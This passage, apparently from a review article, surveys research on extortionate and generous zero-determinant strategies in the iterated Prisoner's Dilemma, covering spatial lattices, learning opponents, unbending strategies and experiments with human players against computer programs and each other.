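In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grim (1996) placed reactive strategies on a two-dimensional grid and found that more generous strategies succeeded there than in Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 experiment, where the winner forgave defections one third of the time.

The lattice also makes it easier for generous players to replace plain defectors (AllD). In the example game with four neighbours, weak selection favours a generous mutant replacing AllD at any slope from 0 to 1, whereas in a large well-mixed population the slope must be above 1/3. Once established, generous players on the lattice also resist AllD at every slope, including slope 0 (classical generous tit-for-tat), because defectors keep ending up next to other defectors.

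Mutants that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else benefit from clustering as well. Repeating Stewart and Plotkin's proof with the lattice weights gives the slope that a generous strategy needs to resist every possible mutant:

s ≥ (k² − k + 1)/(2k² − 2k − 1).

This is 0.57 with four neighbours and 0.64 with three, compared with 0.50 in a large well-mixed population. Players on a network can therefore be more generous towards ordinary defectors, but have to be slightly less generous if mutants can recognise each other.

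*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) presents a more general theory. It covers strategies with any length of memory on any network, but compares whole sets of strategies rather than levels of generosity. The theory gives the ratio b/c above which players cooperate more than half the time under weak selection. On a network where this ratio is 4 for one-shot games, it falls to 2.33 for infinitely repeated games without errors if players can use any deterministic reactive strategy, and to 1.59 if they can use any deterministic memory-one strategy. If players make any mistakes, the reactive strategies lose their whole advantage over one-shot games.

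## Fixed strategies facing opponents who learn

Extortioners fail in a large population mainly because they keep meeting one another. They can't meet one another if the two players in each game come from separate populations, such as hosts and symbionts or buyers and sellers. An extortioner then faces only members of the other population, whose best reply is to cooperate fully.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund point out that this success may not last. Once the opponents always cooperate, an extortioner would earn more by defecting. In the example game, the gain from switching to defection shrinks as χ grows but never falls below 1/3 per round. If the extortioners switch, their opponents stop cooperating and everyone earns nothing. Extortion therefore lasts only if extortioners change their strategy more slowly than their opponents do.

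### Hosts and symbionts

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund tested this in a simulation with b = 3 and c = 1. Each of 80 hosts played the repeated game with its own group of 25 symbionts. Hosts and symbionts with higher payoffs reproduced more often, and each offspring replaced a random member of its species. A symbiont's offspring stayed with the same host, while a new host took its symbionts from other hosts. An offspring's four cooperation probabilities had a 5 per cent chance of differing slightly from its parent's. All hosts and symbionts cooperated unconditionally at the start.

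When both species evolved at the same rate, both moved towards always defecting (AllD). When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they gained at first by cooperating less. But over 1,000 host generations, the hosts evolved extortionate strategies and the symbionts went back to cooperating. The hosts ended up with more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 2 per round, and the symbionts with almost nothing. This is known as the Red King effect, in which the species that evolves more slowly gets the larger share.

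The effect arises because fast symbionts adapt to each host within its lifetime. If a host always defects, its symbionts soon do the same and it gets no payoff, whereas a host that extorts soon has cooperative symbionts. Selection among hosts therefore favours the strategy with the highest payoff after the symbionts have adapted to it.

The hosts received over 90 per cent of the surplus, which corresponds to an extortion factor above 9 if the symbionts cooperate fully. This level of extortion evolved without being built into the model. The evidence comes from only two typical runs, one at each relative speed, so it doesn't show how much slower the hosts need to be.

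### How the slope affects learning

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen studied populations in which everyone evolves, but their payoff formula for two crossing lines also applies to a single learner facing a fixed strategy. Suppose the learner cooperates with some probability, whatever the other player did, and gradually adjusts that probability to earn more. In the example game, going from never cooperating to always cooperating raises the learner's payoff by

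8s/(3 + s),

where s is the slope of the fixed strategy. The baseline doesn't appear in this formula. An extortioner and a generous player with the same slope therefore give a learner the same incentive to cooperate.

If the learner adjusts at a speed proportional to this incentive, a lower slope makes learning slower:

| Fixed player's slope | Learner's gain from full cooperation | Learning time (tit-for-tat = 1) | Extortioner's final payoff | Generous player's final payoff |
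|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 1.1 | 2.05 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.8 | 2.29 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 7.8 | 2.58 | 2 |

A severe extortioner ends up with more but waits longer for it. Suppose the learner starts as a defector and the game lasts h times as long as the learner would need to become fully cooperative against tit-for-tat. If the learner finishes learning within the game, the extortioner averages

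8/(3 + s) − 1/(sh)

per round. This is highest when χ = (√(8h) − 1)/3, for h of at least 2. A generous player averages 2 − 1/(sh), so limited generosity is always better than strong generosity against this learner.

| Length of game h | Best χ | Extortioner with best χ | Extortioner with χ = 10 | Generous player with slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.10 | 1.58 | 1.89 |
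| 100 | 9.1 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

Severe extortion is worthwhile only if the game lasts long enough for the opponent to learn. In a game of intermediate length, mild extortion does better than generosity, but severe extortion does worse than either.

A more flexible learner can also change how it responds to the other player. By the same payoff formula, this learner raises its own baseline against any fixed strategy with a positive slope. Against an extortioner it also lowers its own slope, so it moves towards AllC. Against a generous player it can stop at any strategy that sustains mutual cooperation, because all such strategies earn R.

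### When every path leads to cooperation

Learners who make only small changes might get stuck at a strategy that no small change improves, even though a very different strategy would earn more. Press and Dyson conjectured that a learner facing an extortioner can always find a path to full cooperation. Even if this is true, the extortioner can't count on full cooperation, since the learner might take another path.

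Chen and Zinger (2014) proved in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that a learner always reaches the highest payoff available against a fixed zero-determinant strategy, whichever improvements it makes along the way, if the fixed strategy has a positive slope and 2P < S + T < 2R. The learner can change all four probabilities of its memory-one strategy in any way that keeps raising its payoff, but it must not stop while a small change could still raise it. The fixed player then also gets the most that its line allows.

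The proof is based on how the payoffs change when the learner raises one of its four probabilities of cooperating. The rate of change is a product of factors, each of which is linear in any one of the other three probabilities. Checking the signs of these factors in the eight cases where the other three probabilities are each 0 or 1 is therefore enough. Cooperating more helps the learner except in rare cases, where it makes no difference.

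The learner does not have to cooperate unconditionally. Against an extortioner, it ends up never stopping once it has cooperated. Against a generous player, it only needs to cooperate after mutual cooperation.

Chen and Zinger also give the final payoffs for any baseline and slope. In the example game they are

fixed player: 2 + (1 − s)(2 − l)/(3 + s)

learner: 2 − 3(1 − s)(2 − l)/(3 + s).

Compared with mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, the learner loses three times as much as the fixed player gains. Raising the baseline from 0 to 1 halves both the loss and the gain. At a slope of 1/2, for example, the fixed player's payoff falls from 2.29 to 2.14 and the learner's rises from 1.14 to 1.57. The baseline affects the learner's final payoff but, for the simple learner above, not how quickly the learner reaches it.

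The theorem doesn't establish how long learning takes. It requires that the learner's speed not fall towards zero, and severe extortion can make the gains from learning very small. It also assumes an infinitely long game without discounting. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) instead lets players value future payoffs less than present ones.

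Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, simulated learners who always changed their strategy in the direction of steepest improvement. When S + T was above 2R or below 2P, these learners often got stuck at a strategy that was only locally best, even against zero-determinant strategies with positive slopes. When S + T was in the standard range between 2P and 2R, they could still get stuck if the fixed player used a memory-one strategy outside the zero-determinant class. Noise in either the learning process or the players' moves reduced the problem. An extortioner who relies on an opponent's local learning therefore needs suitable payoffs and precise control over its own strategy.

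### Opponents who refuse to bend

So far only the extortioner has held its strategy fixed. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reversed the roles and looked for fixed strategies that would lead an extortioner to learn to be fair. An unbending strategy, as they define it, must lower the extortioner's payoff whenever χ rises and make that payoff independent of the convergence factor φ. If the payoff depended on φ, the extortioner might avoid the penalty for raising χ by changing φ.

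A generous player meets both requirements. Its line slopes upwards and passes through the payoffs for mutual cooperation. As the extortioner demands more, the point where the two lines cross slides down the generous player's line, so both players earn less. In the example game, an extortioner with slope s earns

2(1 − g)/(1 − gs)

from a generous player with slope g. The table compares two such players with AllC and win-stay lose-shift.

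| χ | Earned from AllC | From win-stay lose-shift | From generous player, g = 0.5 | From generous player, g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| Limit | 2.67 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Against either generous player, the extortioner does best by lowering χ to 1, where its strategy becomes tit-for-tat and both players earn 2. The less generous player punishes extortion much more heavily, so it gives a learning extortioner a stronger reason to be fair.

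Resisting also lowers the unbending player's own payoff while the extortioner holds out. At χ = 2, a player who gives in by playing AllC earns 1.14 per round, while a generous player earns 0.67 with g = 0.5 and only 0.18 with g = 0.9. If the extortioner eventually switches to fairness, resisting beats giving in as long as the switch comes within the first 64 per cent of the game for g = 0.5, or the first 47 per cent for g = 0.9. A less generous player thus exerts more pressure but needs the extortioner to switch sooner.

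Chen and Fu found several kinds of unbending strategies. One kind is all zero-determinant strategies with positive slopes below 1 and a baseline above P, which includes the generous ones. Strategies of another kind always cooperate after mutual cooperation, never cooperate after exploiting the other player, and cooperate with suitable probabilities after being exploited or after mutual defection. The strategy that Chen, Geng and colleagues tested on a lattice is of this second kind. Win-stay lose-shift has the same general form, but it isn't unbending in the example game, because an extortioner earns more from it as χ rises, as the table shows.

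They also let the opponent learn any reactive strategy in a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1. Against an unbending zero-determinant player, the learner always ended up cooperating after the other player cooperated. Some other unbending strategies also led it to cooperation from every starting point, but against others it could end up always defecting, depending on where it started.

When both players learned, unbending players could enforce fairness even while adapting quickly, as long as they kept some of their resistance. Full cooperation and fairness are each the best reply to a different kind of commitment, so learning does not inevitably lead to either. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) compares the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with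 nothing.

### When taking turns is worse than mutual defection

An extortioner is sure to earn at least as much as its opponent only if T + S is at least 2P. The donation game always satisfies this condition, because T + S = b − c and P = 0. If T + S is below 2P, two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than they would by both defecting, and an extortioner's payoff can fall below P. Its shortfall from P is then χ times its opponent's, so it earns less than its opponent.

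Chen and Fu use the payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3. In the long run, an extortioner playing against win-stay lose-shift is exploited in (2 + 3χ)/(3 + 2χ) rounds for every round in which it exploits its opponent. At χ = 2 this ratio is 8/7, so the extortioner earns −0.45 and win-stay lose-shift earns −0.23. As χ rises from 1 without limit, the extortioner's payoff falls from −0.33 towards −0.71, while its opponent's rises from −0.33 towards 0.

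In this game, win-stay lose-shift is unbending and beats every extortioner directly. An extortionate strategy is therefore risky for a player who doesn't know the exact payoffs, because a change in the payoffs can remove its advantage.

### Computer programs against people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs with fixed strategies. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, ten times the conventional 5, 3, 1 and 0.

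Two programs were extortionate and two were generous. Each type had a mild version with a slope of 2/3 and a strong version with a slope of 1/3. To earn as much as possible, students should have cooperated in every round. The strong extortionate program would then have earned 37 cents per round, the mild one 33 and each generous program 30.

The table shows what happened instead. Its cooperation rates come from *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), which reanalysed the data by strength of extortion and generosity. The last column gives a prediction explained below.

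| Program | Slope | Students | Program earned per round | Students cooperated | Predicted from reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1/3 | 16 | 19.2 cents | 29.6% | 33% |
| Mild extortion | 2/3 | 14 | 20.8 cents | 39.5% | 42% |
| Mild generosity | 2/3 | 14 | 23.5 cents | 64.8% | 60% |
| Strong generosity | 1/3 | 16 | 23.7 cents | 70.3% | 65% |

Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, while both generous programs earned less. But the generous programs together earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. The students also earned much more against the generous programs, about 28 cents per round against strong generosity compared with 13 against strong extortion.

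Mild extortion earned slightly more than strong extortion, and the two levels of generosity earned almost the same. With about 15 students per program, these small differences could be due to chance, but the difference between extortion and generosity is much more certain.

Students' cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Their cooperation with the extortionate programs rose only from 30 to 40 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

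Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal as costly punishment. When students cooperated 10 per cent less against the strong extortioner, they lost 1.1 cents per round and the extortioner lost 2.9. In theory, if the extortioner's strategy has slope s, each cent a student gives up costs the extortioner 1/s cents, which is 3 cents at a slope of 1/3 and 1.5 cents at a slope of 2/3. Students can therefore punish a more severe extortioner more heavily at the same cost to themselves.

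The students may not have been punishing extortion deliberately, however. Across all four programs, they cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0 per cent after it had defected. The last column of the table shows how often a player who always responded at these rates would cooperate with each program in a long game. The predicted rates are in the same order as the observed rates and within about five percentage points of them. Simple reciprocity could therefore produce most of the difference in cooperation between the programs, since extortioners defect more often. The calculation doesn't establish the students' motives, because the two percentages combine students who faced different programs, and reciprocity at fixed rates doesn't explain why cooperation with generous programs rose over time.

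Fairness probably mattered too. Against a generous program, the strategy that earns the most also leads to equal payoffs, while against an extortioner it leads to the most unequal ones. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The 2021 reanalysis found that the gap in cooperation between extortion and generosity was larger for the strong programs, where earning more and being fair conflict most. For the mild programs, the gap was just short of statistical significance.

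### Longer games against a known computer

Extortion did better in a later experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They used the same strong extortionate and generous programs, both with a slope of 1/3, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Games lasted 60 or 500 rounds. The researchers told half the students that they were playing a fixed computer program, and the other half only that their opponent was fixed. Each of the eight combinations of program, game length and information had 32 students, 256 in all.

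Extortion earned more than generosity only when students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a computer. In that case, extortioners averaged 2.94 per round and generous programs averaged 2.26. Half of the extortioners averaged more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

| Length | Students knew it was a computer | Which program earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds | Yes | Extortion |
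| 60 rounds | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 rounds | No | Generosity |
| 60 rounds | No | Generosity |

In the 500-round games where students knew they were playing a computer, they cooperated about equally with both programs, 68 per cent of the time with the extortioner and 65 per cent with the generous one. Extortion earns more than generosity when opponents cooperate equally often. Against a player who cooperates at random in two thirds of rounds, the strong extortioner earns 3.00 per round and the strong generous player earns 2.43.

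Against an opponent who cooperated at random, the extortioner would have needed a cooperation rate of only about 43 per cent to match what strong generosity earned in the earlier experiment, but the rate it actually got was 30 per cent.

Students who knew they faced a computer gradually cooperated more with the extortioner, from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. The extortioner's payoff averaged 3.13 over the last 60 rounds. Students who did not know they faced a computer became less cooperative over 500 rounds of extortion. More time to learn therefore helps an extortioner only if its opponent will accept an unequal result.

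Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. In support of this, students who knew about the computer were more likely to cooperate after it had defected. Game length may also have mattered for reasons other than learning, since behaviour in the first 60 rounds of the long games already differed from behaviour in the short ones.

### A bonus for outscoring the opponent

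In both experiments a program played the extortioner's part, so punishment could not change its strategy. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) let people play each other instead. They analysed 49 rounds played by 51 pairs of students in Kiel, with the same euro payoffs as in the 2014 experiment. Fifteen pairs played the ordinary game. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner. In the other 18 pairs, either player could win this bonus.

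| Bonus | Pairs | Cooperation | Both defected | Earned per round, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 55% | 24% | 23.1 cents |
| One player eligible | 18 | 35% | 46% | 18.9 cents |
| Both players eligible | 18 | 35% | 45% | 19.0 cents |

Ten of the 18 players whose partners were not eligible for the bonus won it. Their partners often defected in response to being exploited, but players whose behaviour resembled extortion were no more willing to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. They became less willing when only one player could win the bonus.

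Excluding the €10 bonus, the extortion-like players earned less than the partners of generous-like players in the ordinary game, but with the bonus they earned more. The bonus was worth about 20 cents per round, slightly more than the average player earned from the game itself. It was therefore reasonable for a player who could win the bonus to lose part of the joint payoff in order to stay ahead.

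These players had no preset slopes. Becks and Milinski chose which players to classify as extortionate or generous partly by comparing their earnings with their partners', and then tested whether the payoffs followed the expected pattern. This selection made the pattern more likely to appear, and they say the behaviour was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. The comparison between the three groups is stronger evidence because it includes everyone. It shows that the chance of winning a bonus reduced cooperation, but it doesn't show that people settled on a particular extortion factor.

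Extortion also made people less willing to play with the same partner again. On a scale from 1 (very willing) to 7 (not at all willing), partners of generous-like players averaged 2.0, while partners of extortion-like players averaged 5.1 when only the extortioner could win the bonus. Some of these partners might have left if they had been free to.

### Why the experiments differ

The programs had a slope of 1/3 in both the strong versions of the 2014 experiment and all of Wang and colleagues' games, so the level of extortion can't explain why the results differ. People responded to the same level differently. The theory assumes that adapting opponents care only about their own payoff and have enough time to learn what raises it. Students came close to meeting these assumptions in long games against opponents they knew were computers. In the other games, they had too little time, were unwilling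 to accept inequality, or both.

The bonus instead changed the extortioner's incentives. Without it, punishment made extortion less profitable than generosity, so a player who could adapt had a reason to become fairer, as the theory of unbending strategies predicts. The bonus rewarded players for earning more than their partners, which extortioners do even when both earn little.

Unequal power can have a similar effect. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that extortionate strategies readily emerged when players differed in strategic power. An opponent who can't easily retaliate has little choice but to accept the extortioner's terms.

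Letting the opponent see those terms may also help. In the asymmetric game in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, some participants could see the other player's probability of cooperating, while others saw only the outcome of each round. Extortionate players who cooperated often enough got more cooperation when their probabilities were visible. An opponent who can see the probability doesn't need many rounds to infer the strategy from the player's moves.
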